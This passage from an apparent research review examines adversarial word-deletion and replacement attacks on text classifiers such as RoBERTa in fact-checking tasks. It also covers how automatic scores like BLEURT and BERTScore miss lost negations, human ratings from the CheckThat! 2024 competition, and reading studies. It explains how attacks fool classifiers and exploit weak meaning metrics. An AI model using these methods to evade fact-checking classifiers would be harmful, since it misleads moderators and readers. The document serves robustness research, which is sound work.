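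More recently, Do, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *InstructCMP*, instructed Llama 2, Meta's open general-purpose language model, to remove the less important words from a sentence. People rated 100 results from each of three collections. Without extra training, the 13-billion-parameter version scored 3.9 to 4.1 out of 5 for grammar, factual consistency with the original and informativeness.

The model sometimes rephrased a passage when deletion would have broken the grammar. For example, it changed "which features" to "featuring" after leaving out the title of a short story. Some of the good grammar therefore comes from rephrasing, which a pure deletion attack can't do. We also can't tell from the ratings whether this system is better or worse than the 2015 one, because the two studies used different sentences and raters and may have deleted different amounts.

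But the reference compressions in the later study suggest that the amount deleted matters little by itself. For news sentences, they kept only 45% of the original length and scored 4.03 for grammar and 4.11 for factual consistency. For broadcast transcripts, they kept 76% but scored slightly lower, at 3.92 and 3.88, though the transcripts may have been less tidy to begin with.

A readable summary can still lose many facts. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) tested a method that deletes words from news articles and has a language model reconstruct the text from the rest. Four annotators checked three to five facts in each of 54 reconstructions. About half the facts survived when the method kept half of the text, and only 3% survived when it kept a tenth. Most of the lost facts were left out rather than stated wrongly, which is consistent with the deletions mostly removing details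 and leaving weaker statements.

Deletions of the same size can affect a language model differently, depending on which words are removed. *SELD* (2026) studied software that shortens a text before a model answers questions about it. Deleting the words that supported an answer lowered the models' scores (out of 100) by 25 to 34 points more than deleting an equal length of other words. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026), keeping words selected by a trained model worked better than keeping random words in every comparison. On one dataset, both methods kept about a quarter of the words in the sentences that held the answers, so the words selected from those sentences were apparently more useful.

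Compression systems delete words that a reader can do without, but BeamAttack does not check whether a reader needs the words it deletes. Fazla and colleagues suspect that these deletions account for many of the attacked texts that human judges found nonsensical.

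## Do automatic similarity scores notice a missing word?

Most automatic similarity scores fall when a word is missing, but the fall is often small and may not reflect how much the word mattered. A text that has lost its "not" can score as high as, or higher than, one in which a word was replaced with a harmless synonym. Researchers often use these scores to judge whether an attack kept the meaning, so a deletion that changes the meaning but barely lowers the score makes the attack look better than it is.

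### Character similarity

The character part of the BODEGA score is based on edit distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. The table compares five changes to "The vaccine does not cause infertility".

| Change | Edits | Character similarity | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "not" | 4 | 0.89 | No, it says the opposite |
| Delete "The" | 4 | 0.89 | Nearly |
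| Delete "does" | 5 | 0.87 | Yes, for most readers |
| Replace "vaccine" with "jab" | 6 | 0.84 | Yes |
| Delete "infertility" | 12 | 0.68 | No, the claim is incomplete |

Deleting "not" reverses the claim but lowers the similarity score no more than deleting "The", and less than replacing "vaccine" with a synonym. In a fact-checking text of average length (47 words, or perhaps 250 characters), the score would still be 0.98 after deleting "not".

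The BODEGA score uses BLEURT to measure meaning, so none of this is a flaw in the character score. But the combined score can only penalise a lost "not" properly if BLEURT does.

### Cosine similarity of sentence vectors

A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a whole sentence into one vector. TextFooler uses one called the Universal Sentence Encoder to compare the altered text with the original. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of the two vectors,

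cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries and |u| is the length of u.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) used an encoder called SONAR to compare two long sentences about research grants. They differed only in that funding "may be available" in one and "may very well be available" in the other. Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. The order of the sentences doesn't affect the score, so an attack that deleted the negation would also score 0.98. This is only one pair, but the sentences are about as long as an average fact-checking text.

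*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that "not" does change the vectors produced by encoders that match text with images. It subtracted the vector for a phrase such as "dog" from the vector for "not dog". The difference was 31% as long as the vectors themselves and pointed in a broadly similar direction for different phrases. The vectors therefore contained the negation, and the problem came from how the systems compared them.

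A shift of that size lowers cosine similarity only slightly. If two vectors of length 1 are a distance d apart, their cosine similarity is 1 − d²/2, so a distance of 0.31 gives 0.95. In a longer sentence, one "not" probably moves the vector less, and a distance of 0.2 gives 0.98.

The definition of similarity is also part of the problem. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual definition is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation. By that definition, the vaccine sentence and its opposite are similar, since both are about vaccines and infertility. Morris and colleagues had the same concern about asking people how "similar" two texts are. A high cosine similarity is reasonable evidence that an attack kept the topic, but weak evidence that it kept the claim.

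### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, compare texts token by token. (This is yet another Zhang.) BERT gives every token a vector that reflects its context. The method pairs each token of the original with the most similar token of the altered text, and the average of these similarities is the recall, R. Precision, P, is the average in the other direction, starting from the tokens of the altered text. The two combine into

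F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A deletion mainly lowers recall. If each word of the vaccine sentence is one token and identical words have a similarity of 1, deleting "not" leaves five words that all have perfect matches in the original, so precision is 1. The deleted "not" has to pair with another word, such as "does". If we assign that pair an invented similarity of 0.6, recall is 5.6/6, or 0.93, and F1 is 0.97.

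Inserting a word lowers precision instead, and replacing one lowers both precision and recall. If "jab" and "vaccine" have a similarity of 0.8, swapping them gives precision and recall of 5.8/6 and an F1 of 0.97. This harmless swap gets the same score, to two decimal places, as the deletion that reverses the claim. In a 47-word text, deleting "not" would leave F1 at 0.996 on the same assumptions.

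Real scores will differ somewhat because the vectors depend on context. Deleting "not" changes the vectors of words such as "cause", so precision also falls below 1. BERTScore can therefore reflect more than the loss of one word, unlike a simple count of shared words.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues also tried an optional weighting that gives rare tokens more influence. A token that appears in a share p of the reference texts gets a weight of −log(p). If "not" appears in one text in 10 and "infertility" in one in 1,000, their weights are 2.3 and 6.9, so losing "infertility" counts three times as much as losing "not". Giving common words less weight makes sense for "the" and "of", but it also makes the score less sensitive to a missing "not".

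Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so a score like 0.97 looks more reassuring than it should. The paper therefore offers a rescaled version, (F1 − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score for random pairs of sentences. If b were 0.85, for example, an F1 of 0.97 would become 0.80. Rescaling makes the scores easier to interpret but doesn't change how the texts rank, so a reversed claim that ranked above a paraphrase still does.

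### What BLEURT learned about missing words

BLEURT takes both texts together as input and predicts the rating a person would give. Sellam, Das and Parikh (*BLEURT*, 2020) built it by training BERT further in two stages, first on artificial pairs of texts and then on human ratings, mostly of machine translations.

For the artificial pairs, Sellam and colleagues made about 6.5 million altered versions of 1.8 million Wikipedia passages. They made some by masking words and having BERT fill them in, and others by machine-translating passages into another language and back. They then deleted random words from about 30% of the altered versions to prepare BLEURT for faulty systems that produce empty or cut-off sentences.

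That is rather different from preparing BLEURT for an attack. The program chose the number of words to delete at random, with every number up to the length of the sentence equally likely. In a 20-word sentence, it deleted a single word only about one time in 20, and about 10 words on average. It also made these deletions on top of the other changes, so the training can't have included many sentences that were intact except for one missing word.

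No person rated the artificial pairs. The training targets came from other software:

- BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words and word sequences
- BERTScore
- translation models, which estimated how likely one text was to be a back-translation of the other
- a classifier that judged whether the original entailed the altered text, contradicted it or did neither.

A further target recorded whether an altered text came from back-translation or from filling in masked words.

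BLEU and ROUGE have no special penalty for losing a negation. The entailment classifier can supply one, because deleting "not" usually produces a contradiction. But it checks entailment in only one direction. "A small dog barked" entails "A dog barked", so deleting "small" should get the same label as a perfect paraphrase. Training on this target can therefore teach BLEURT to penalize a reversed meaning but not a lost detail.

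Sellam and colleagues tested each target by training BLEURT on it alone and by leaving it out. Entailment, BERTScore and the translation estimates improved BLEURT's agreement with human ratings, while BLEU and ROUGE reduced it. They didn't vary how the text was altered, so the experiments don't show what deleting words contributed. Training on human ratings in the second stage may have corrected some of what BLEURT learned earlier, at least for omissions that are common in machine translation. The competition used a later version, BLEURT-20, whose training may differ.

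### Tests with one error at a time

*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) tested BLEURT-20 and 13 other scores on 35 kinds of change. Each change usually introduced a single error into a good machine translation of a news or informational sentence. Each score compared both the intact and the altered translation with a human translation of the same sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the intact version scored higher, with ties counting as failures.

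| Score | Prepositional phrase deleted | Negation changed | Number replaced | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character error rate | 73.6 | 91.0 | 80.4 | 81.9 |
| BLEU | 79.2 | 91.3 | 89.0 | 78.7 |
| BERTScore | 94.2 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| BLEURT-20 | 97.1 | 99.8 | 98.7 | 98.1 |

The negation test mostly added a "not" and rarely removed one, but four of the ten kinds of error that Karpinska and colleagues classed as critical removed a noun, a main verb, a subject or a name. BLEURT-20 averaged 98.8% across all ten, so it clearly penalises missing words. Scores that only count matching characters or words did much worse on a missing adjective or adverb, rating the intact version higher 54% to 84% of the time.

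The poor result for character error rate, which is based on edit distance, doesn't apply to attacks. Suppose the human translator wrote "She left on Monday" and the software wrote "On Monday she left". Edit distance counts the moved phrase twice, once as a deletion and once as an insertion, so deleting it from the software's version can bring the two closer. In an attack, the altered text is compared with the original, so every deletion lowers the character score.

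For an attack, the size of the fall matters more than whether there is one, because BODEGA multiplies the scores themselves. Karpinska and colleagues measured it with the ratio

z = (intact score − altered score) / (intact score − score for an empty text).

If the intact translation scores 0.80, the altered one 0.77 and an empty text 0.20, z is 0.03/0.60, or 0.05. This means the error lowers the score 5% as much as deleting the entire text would.

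By this measure, the scores based on neural networks often fell more for minor errors than for serious ones. A wrong number lowered them by between 0.4% and 7%, depending on the score, while repeating the last word four times lowered them by between 9% and 72%. BERTScore fell by 33% when the whole sentence was put in lower case, which a reader would hardly mind, but by only 4.4% when a number was wrong, even though a wrong year can make a claim false.

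BLEURT-20 shows some of the same pattern. For each test, the paper gives a t value, which is the fall in the average score relative to how much the scores vary. On roughly equal numbers of sentences, the t value was 50.9 when a word was repeated four times, 41.5 when the negation was changed and 25.7 when a phrase was deleted. Repeating a word therefore lowered the scores more clearly than changing the negation, which reversed the sentence's meaning.

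### Language models as judges

Researchers now often ask a language model to grade texts instead of computing a score. A good model can explain what "not" does to a sentence but may not apply that knowledge when grading. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations. A judge model had to decide whether a chatbot's reply met a written criterion. Reversing the criterion's meaning while keeping the reply the same changed the verdict in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA.

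The paper's standard, that the verdict should change every time, is too strict, because a reply that never mentions doctors fails both "advises seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". But such cases would have to be very common to explain rates this low. A bigger limitation here is that the reversal was in the instructions, not in the text under review, so the result is only indirect evidence about deletion.

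*BabelJudge* (2026) tests more directly whether a judge marks down an incomplete response. It removes names and other capitalised words, or cuts off the final sentences. It applies the same rules in every language, which may make the results hard to compare. German capitalises all nouns, so the rule for names would probably remove far more from a German text than from an English one.

Another of its tests pads a response with repeated sentences to detect judges that favour length. A judge with this bias may also give a text a lower score after a deletion, even when the missing words added nothing, and so appear to be good at detecting lost meaning.

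### Choosing and grading with the same score

BeamAttack returns whichever of its successful texts, usually 10, BLEURT rates closest to the original. The competition then graded that text with BLEURT-20. BLEURT's score is M = T + E, where T is the true closeness in meaning and E is BLEURT's error. Choosing the highest M favours texts with a high T, as intended, but it also favours texts that BLEURT overrates.

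Suppose that all 10 texts are equally close to the original, and that BLEURT's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 10 such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the chosen text will score about 0.08 too high on average, even though it is no closer to the original than the others. If the true closeness varies as much as the errors do, about half of the gain in score reflects closer meaning. The inflation is probably smaller in practice, because the 10 texts share most of their words and BLEURT's errors on them are likely to be similar.

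Some of those errors will follow a pattern. If BLEURT penalizes a lost "not" or a changed year too lightly, a text with that fault will tend to score higher than an accurate but clumsy paraphrase. The search before the final choice makes such faults more common, because removing the evidence for a label is a good way to change a classifier's decision. Karpinska and colleagues chose their errors without regard to any classifier, so BLEURT-20's 98% may not hold for the texts an attack finds.

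Selection by BLEURT can't fully explain why texts with altered meanings score highly. OpenFact's main attack chose changes by their effect on the victim, not by BLEURT. Its fact-checking texts against RoBERTa still averaged 0.82 for meaning, close to BeamAttack's 0.84, though human judges thought most texts in both sets had lost the original meaning. On the same task, TurQUaz, which came third, mainly split words with spaces and swapped in similar-looking characters. Przybyła and colleagues report that its texts averaged only 0.75 on BLEURT, with the same 100% success rate. BLEURT apparently penalised broken spelling more than wrong or missing words.

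Grading with a score that the attack did not use would remove the advantage that comes from selection. BERTScore is convenient, but BLEURT was trained partly to predict it, so the two may well overrate some of the same texts.

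## What did human judges say about attacked texts?

In the CheckThat! 2024 competition, human judges found that only 7% of the BeamAttack texts they rated kept their original meaning, the lowest share for any of the six attacks. BeamAttack can delete words, but there is no direct evidence that deletion caused the low rating, and attacks that only replace words often did nearly as badly.

### How the judges rated the texts

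Przybyła and colleagues randomly sampled 100 successful attacks from each of the six teams. All the sampled attacks came from the fact-checking task and targeted RoBERTa, the classifier trained to resist attacks. The organisers chose fact checking because even a small edit can change a claim and its correct label, so automatic similarity scores are least trustworthy there.

Judges saw each original together with its altered version, with the differences highlighted, and chose one of three categories:

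- *Preserved*: the meaning, context and intent were essentially the same.
- *Changed*: the meaning was noticeably different, for example because of a new year, name or place, even if the two texts were still related.
- *No sense*: the altered text did not make any sense.

Six judges came from the competing teams and six from the organisers. One judge from each group rated each pair of texts, and another organiser settled disagreements. If all three chose different categories, the answer given with the most confidence counted.

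The first two judges reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the judges agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.52 means that they agreed on 71% of the pairs, leaving nearly 3 in 10 for the third judge. Valle-Aguilera, Gutiérrez-Megías and colleagues (2024), in *SINAI at CheckThat! 2024*, a paper by one of the competing teams, give a slightly higher kappa of 0.59. On either figure, many of the texts were hard to classify.

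### The results and the automatic ranking

The table compares the human ratings with the competition's automatic ranking, which used the average BODEGA score over all tasks and victims. The team TextTrojaners entered BeamAttack. The last column is the success rate multiplied by the share of successful texts that kept their meaning.

| Team | Main changes | Automatic rank | Success on the rated task | Meaning preserved | Successful and preserved |
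|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 6 | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters, replaced words | 5 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | Split words, look-alike characters | 3 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | Replaced words | 4 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact | Replaced words, some merged words | 1 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Replaced and deleted words | 2 | 100% | 7% | 7% |

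The judges ranked the automatic ranking's top two attacks last and its bottom two first. The order of the last three teams isn't reliable, because a gap of 4 or even 7 points could easily arise by chance in samples of 100. But the gap between those three and the rest is far too large to be chance.

The judges rated only successful attacks, which favours a team whose attack rarely works but does little damage when it succeeds. If failures are counted, MMU_NLP and TurQUaz rank ahead of SINAI. However, Valle-Aguilera and colleagues report a 92% success rate on what appears to be the same task, which would put SINAI well ahead. The three attacks that mainly change whole words are far behind in both cases.

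Replacing a letter with one that looks like it, such as "l" with "1", leaves the word readable, so judges unsurprisingly thought the meaning had survived. They didn't have to say whether the text looked suspicious. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that readers might refuse to engage with a post with oddly shaped letters, so the 99% may overstate how useful SINAI's attack would be in practice.

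Splitting words did more damage to meaning, even though it deletes nothing. A split can create new words, as when "together" becomes "to get her", and the organisers report that judges put a high proportion of TurQUaz's texts in the "no sense" category.

SINAI's attack deletes any one-character token it selects instead of replacing it with a similar character. Valle-Aguilera and colleagues report that many of their successes on short texts, which include the fact-checking texts, came from removing punctuation marks. They don't say how many of the 100 rated texts had lost a punctuation mark, but the 99% rating suggests that such deletions did little harm. This is weak evidence about deleting words, since a missing quotation mark usually matters less than a missing noun.

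### Did deletion make the texts nonsensical?

Fazla and colleagues, who added deletion to BeamAttack, report that judges classified 7% of their team's texts as preserved, 63% as changed and 30% as nonsensical. These ratings contradict an earlier claim by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. In the first paper on the extended BeamAttack, they wrote that replacing, skipping or removing words, combined with a masked language model, ensured that the sentence "remains semantically correct".

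The organisers and the team offer the same explanation for the 63%. RoBERTa, which proposes the replacements, picks words that fit the context, whether or not they mean the same as the original word. For example, "The band formed in 1990" is as natural as "The band formed in 1991".

The two papers also give similar explanations for the 30%. Przybyła and colleagues write that removing a word without adjusting the words that must agree with it "may lead to nonsensical sentences". Fazla and colleagues "suspect" that deletion contributed significantly. This is plausible because BeamAttack has no grammar check, but neither paper reports how many of the nonsensical texts had lost a word.

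Fazla and colleagues then looked more closely at the nonsensical texts and described two kinds of fault, both caused by replacing words. Some replacements leave the grammar intact but make the sentence absurd, as when "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" becomes "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". Others also break the grammar, as in a quotation about fanaticism where the attack changed seven words, three of them to "advertisement" or a garbled form of it.

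Both examples have as many words after the attack as before, except that in the second a punctuation mark replaces "Fanaticism", which effectively deletes the subject of the sentence. That example contains the hashtag #JeSuisCharlie, so it probably comes from the rumour task, which used tweets about the shooting at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The judges did not rate any texts from that task.

The attack often made odd replacements across its whole output. It introduced "facts" in 559 cases, "advertisement" in 488 and "caps" in 301. Such words can easily turn a sentence into nonsense even when nothing is deleted.

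The number of queries also limits how many words the attack can have changed. On this task, ranking the words of an average text takes about 48 queries, and trying changes to the first word takes about 80 more. Changing a second word takes up to 4,800, but the whole search averaged only 499. If the search works as the paper describes, at most about 8% of the texts can have gone through a full second round, so most of the rated texts probably differed from the original by a single word.

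In that first round, the attack tries one deletion and about 80 replacements. To be chosen, the deletion usually has to fool the classifier and then score higher on BLEURT than at least nine other texts that also fool it, nearly all of them replacements.

Deletion does not seem to have been the main cause of the nonsensical texts. The part-of-speech figures discussed earlier suggest that, across all tasks, at most about 1 in 10 successful single-word changes was an ordinary deletion. At that rate, about 10 of the 100 rated texts would have lost a word. Even if judges called all 10 nonsensical, the other 20 nonsensical texts would have to come from replacement. This estimate is rough because it assumes that fact checking was typical and that Fazla and colleagues counted deletions as single-word changes.

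Przybyła and colleagues published the rated pairs, so researchers could check this directly by lining up the words of each original and its altered version, separating the texts that lost a word from those with only replacements, and comparing the two groups' ratings.

Palöri's attack replaces words with ones that a language model proposes, and the organisers describe no step that deletes any. Judges still found that 86% of its texts had lost their meaning, compared with 93% for BeamAttack. OpenFact gives weaker evidence about replacement alone because it used CLARE, which can merge words, on this task. The organisers looked through OpenFact's texts and found altered times and places, which suggests that replacement was the main problem there too.

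### What the fact-checking ratings measure

Fact checking is probably the competition task where meaning is hardest to preserve, since almost any change to a name, date or number alters the claim. The same attacks might have preserved meaning more often on partisan news, where a classifier judges the style of a whole article. We therefore can't assume that BeamAttack preserves meaning only 7% of the time in general.

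The judges also rated meaning, and a text can lose its original meaning while its label stays correct. If an attack replaces the wrong year for an event in a false claim with another wrong year, the claim's meaning changes but it is still false. The share of texts with the correct label could therefore be well above 7%. Estimating it would require asking judges whether the evidence in each altered text still supports or refutes the claim.

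The three categories fit especially poorly when a deletion only removes a detail. In the earlier example of the 1998 bridge collapse, deleting the year makes the sentence less informative but not wrong. One judge could reasonably say that the core message survived, and another that the missing year changed the meaning. A separate category for lost detail would have made the results more useful for studying deletion.

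The highlighting made the judges stricter than ordinary readers, who see only the altered text and would probably notice fewer of the changes. Without the original, a reader may have no way to tell that a year has changed or a word is missing. But the ratings measure how much the texts changed, and the highlighting was appropriate for that because judges can't decide whether a change preserved the meaning if they overlook it.

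Half of the first two judgements came from competitors, who knew how these attacks work and could perhaps recognise a rival's texts, or their own if they were given any. Pairing each competitor with an organiser should have limited any bias, and bias seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 62% and 14%.

### How much meaning replacement alone destroys

Other studies have asked people about attacks that only replace words. Morris and colleagues showed people reviews altered by two such attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, and asked whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues had proposed.

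On a scale from 0 to 1, the 3.28 would be 0.57, much worse than the 0.91 that judges in the original TextFooler study gave its altered film reviews. Those judges were asked about similarity instead of meaning, which probably explains much of the gap. Both studies were small. Dyrmishi and colleagues list ten participants for the study by Morris and colleagues and two for the original TextFooler study.

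In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers judge replacements one at a time. They attacked BERT with four methods and took 100 replaced words from each. Crowdworkers saw a short fragment of the text before and after each change, with the changed word highlighted as in the competition, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning.

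Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5, the value for "somewhat agree". The share was 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. PWWS takes synonyms from a dictionary, while the other two choose words with a masked language model, as BeamAttack does. If most of the rated BeamAttack texts did have only one changed word, BeamAttack's 7% is about what we'd expect from replacement alone. The scales and texts were different, so the close match with BERT-Attack is partly luck.

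BAE's result also shows that requiring a high similarity score does not guarantee better human ratings. BAE accepts a change only if the sentence vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.936, while BERT-Attack requires only 0.2, yet BAE received the lower ratings.

Hauser and colleagues also estimate how many complete attacks preserve the meaning, counting an attack as valid only if every replacement in it is acceptable. They estimate the chance that an attack with i replacements is valid as pⁱ, where p is the share of replacements that are acceptable. For TextFooler, p is 0.24, so an attack with three replacements has about a 1.4% chance of being valid. Averaging over the actual numbers of replacements, they conclude that only 1% to 4% of successful attacks are valid, depending on the method.

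They argue that this estimate is, if anything, too generous, because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes even if each one is acceptable. But the formula also treats the replacements as independent, which could make the estimate too low. If 48% of the replacements were acceptable in half of the texts and none were in the other half, the average would still be 24%, but 5.5% of the attacks with three replacements would pass. Rejecting a long review because of one poor synonym is also rather strict. The exact range of 1% to 4% is therefore doubtful, though the low ratings for single replacements are good evidence that these attacks often change a text's meaning.

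### Labels survive more often than meanings

Replacing words changes the correct label less often than deleting them. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) attacked a RoBERTa classifier using 170 film reviews and asked people to rate the sentiment of the altered reviews. For the four automatic attacks, the raters found that 82% to 93% of the texts that fooled the classifier kept their original sentiment. The next table compares three studies' results for the attacks that Hauser and colleagues tested.

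| Attack | Single replacements that kept the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Texts that kept the label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Successful texts that kept the label (Mozes and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 86% | 93% |
| PWWS | 13% | 75% | Not tested |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71% | Not tested |
| BAE | 3% | 55% | 82% |

The attacks come in the same order in the first two columns, so replacements that change the meaning more often also seem more likely to change the label. But even TextFooler, which kept the label most often, usually failed the test of meaning. One of its texts in the study by Mozes and colleagues shows how an attack can change the meaning but keep the label. A reviewer wonders how famous actors could take part in "one of the dullest movies" ever, and the attack changes "dullest" to "neatest". This reverses the meaning of the key word, but the judges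 still rated the review as very negative, presumably because the rest of the sentence is so scornful.

Fact-checking texts rarely have this redundancy. If an attack changes the only date in a claim, no other word expresses the same fact. That may be why word replacement looks much worse in the competition than in most sentiment studies.

The higher figures from Mozes and colleagues also depend on how they counted. They averaged the ratings of about 3.5 people per text and left out 80 texts whose average was exactly neutral. Attacks may have made some of those reviews ambiguous. Dyrmishi and colleagues counted each participant's answers separately and included shorter reviews, where one changed word matters more. Their participants also thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts.

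In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, CLARE tied with BAE for the lowest share of correct labels, at 55%. CLARE, BAE and BERT-Attack all use a masked language model to choose words, and they averaged 61%, compared with 82% for the three attacks that search greedily through lists of similar words. CLARE's low score therefore doesn't show that merging is harmful.

Mozes and colleagues also had people carry out the attack. The 43 participants could replace words but not delete or insert any, and were told to preserve the meaning and grammar. They fooled the classifier on 49% of the reviews, but only 58% of those successes kept the original sentiment. Despite their instructions, participants seem to have often changed the reviewer's opinion, which is an easy way to change the classifier's decision.

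Some studies by the developers of an attack report more favourable results. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), people's accuracy at labelling film reviews was only 2% lower after the attack. But the study used the majority answer of five people for each text, which hides much of the confusion among individuals. If each person independently has an 80% chance of choosing the right label, the majority will be right 94% of the time.

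The two standards can rank attacks differently. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), crowdworkers judged TextFooler's sentences the most natural and the most similar to the originals, but the attack that the paper introduces preserved the sentiment better. The comparison used only 50 texts per method. An attack with a good average can also fail badly on a particular text. IGA had the highest share of correct labels in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, at 87.5%, but *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, includes a review in which IGA changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic".

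### Stricter rules for replacement

Morris and colleagues tried to fix TextFooler by tightening its rules. They required each new word to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the old one, raised the minimum similarity of the sentence vectors to 0.98, and rejected changes that introduced grammatical errors. On three collections of reviews, the average rating for meaning rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18, but the attack's success rate fell from 85–93% to 5–14%.

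The limit on word similarity made the most difference. On Yelp reviews, the attack succeeded 5.3% of the time with all three rules. Removing only the word limit raised this to 74.6%, compared with 22.9% for removing only the sentence rule and 5.8% for removing only the grammar rule. A deletion attack can't use the word limit, so it would have to rely on the other two rules, which did much less to restrain TextFooler.

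## How do people and models cope with text that has words missing?

Readers often overlook a missing function word or supply it without noticing, so some deletions have almost no effect on their understanding. One weakness of models is that they may keep the same answer, with high confidence, after the text has lost nearly every word a person would need to reach it.

### How often readers notice a gap

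*Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* (Huang and Staub, 2021) reports how often readers missed such errors in an experiment. Fifty-one students read sentences while a camera tracked their eyes. Each of 36 test sentences had four versions. One was correct, such as "Amanda jumped off the swing and landed on her feet". For this sentence, the other three left out "the" before "swing", repeated "the" or repeated "swing". After each test sentence, the students answered "Was there anything wrong with that sentence?" Another 72 sentences came with questions about their content, to encourage the students to read for meaning instead of proofreading.

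The students noticed 90% of the repeated nouns, 67% of the missing "the"s and only 46% of the repeated "the"s. They reported an error in about 3% of the correct sentences. The students knew they might be asked about errors. People scrolling through posts don't expect to be asked and would probably overlook more than a third of the missing "the"s.

Where the students looked explains only a little of this. Cutter, Paterson and Filik (2024), in *Eye-movements during reading and noisy-channel inference making*, note that the students caught 71% of the omissions when they looked directly at the words on both sides of the gap, and 64% when they looked at only one of them. Slow readers noticed a missing "the" no more often than fast ones. Huang and Staub also report a test with 17 children aged seven and eight, who read slowly and rarely skipped a word. The children reported 31% of the omissions,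 but they also reported errors in 17% of the correct sentences, so they may have really noticed only about one omission in six.

Errors that readers miss don't seem to disrupt their eye movements. When the students overlooked a repeated "the", their eyes moved just as they did over a correct sentence. Staub, McMurray and Wickett (2024) reach the same conclusion in *Perceptual inference corrects function word errors in reading*.

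### Guessing what the writer meant

Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, offer an explanation known as the noisy-channel account. Writers drop words and readers misperceive them, so a sensible reader works out what the writer probably intended. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an intended sentence S_i, given the perceived sentence S_p, is

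P(S_i | S_p) ∝ P(S_i) × P(S_p | S_i).

P(S_i) is how likely someone is to mean the sentence S_i, and P(S_p | S_i) is how likely an error is to turn S_i into S_p, the sentence on the page.

"The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that the candle received the daughter. Suppose, using invented figures, that people intend the sensible message, with "to" before "the daughter", 500 times as often as the absurd one, and that "to" goes missing from one sentence in 100. The odds that a "to" is missing are then 500 × 1/100, or 5 to 1. "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" is just as absurd, and would make sense without "to". But if a stray "to" slips into only one sentence in 1,000, the odds of an error are 500 × 1/1,000, or 1 to 2, and the reader should take the sentence literally.

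Gibson and colleagues expect stray words to be rarer than missing ones, because an omission removes one of the few words in the sentence, while an insertion requires picking one particular word from the whole vocabulary.

To test this, researchers asked people questions such as "Did the daughter receive something/someone?" after such absurd sentences. A reader who answers yes after the first candle sentence has mentally added "to". *Language processing over a noisy channel* (Gibson, 2016) reports that people took a sentence literally 46.0% of the time when it seemed to have lost one word and 66.1% when it seemed to have gained one, so they repaired about 54% of the apparent deletions and 34% of the apparent insertions. When a repair needed two changes, as in turning "The ball kicked the girl" into "The ball was kicked by the girl", they kept the literal meaning 93.4% of the time.

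The surrounding sentences also affected how people read a sentence. When the repair would have involved a single word, readers took the sentence literally 56.1% of the time on average. This fell to 42.7% when half of the 60 filler sentences contained errors, because readers then had more reason to suspect another mistake. It increased to 72.6% when the share of absurd sentences rose from one in eight to five in sixteen.

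It is less clear what these answers show about reading. Huang and Staub point out that someone who answers yes may only be giving the answer that seems expected. Cutter and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Liu and others, in which people made the usual misinterpretations but could reproduce the sentences with 99% accuracy. Those readers apparently noticed that "to" was missing and took this for the writer's mistake. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* describes the source of such readings as still controversial. Perception probably plays some part, because Cutter and colleagues found that where people looked was associated with whether they made the repair. Adults aged 65 to 87 also made more repairs than those aged 18 to 26. A conscious repair is worse for an attacker than an unconscious one, because the reader understands the message but also knows that something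 is wrong with the text.

In the experiment with "the", readers overlooked an extra one more often than a missing one, which doesn't quite fit the account that they repair deletions more readily than insertions. Huang and Staub suggest that readers mistake the second "the" for the first one seen again, which happens easily when the eyes move in jumps. The errors readers overlook may therefore depend on how they tend to misread as well as on the mistakes writers make.

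### What readers would do with an attacked text

None of these experiments used texts from a deletion attack, so applying their results to such texts is still a prediction. That prediction is fairly safe for missing articles. Readers will probably overlook many of them and repair most of the others, because usually only "a" or "the" fits the gap.

A missing content word is harder to restore. If an attack removes "quietly" from "The council quietly approved the new budget", the sentence is still grammatical and plausible, so the reader has no reason to suspect a missing word and never learns that the approval was quiet. If the attack removes "approved", the reader will probably notice but can't tell whether the council approved, rejected or postponed the budget. *Verb omission errors*, by Bergen, Levy and Gibson, extends the noisy-channel account to missing verbs, but a reader can infer that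 a verb is missing without knowing which one.

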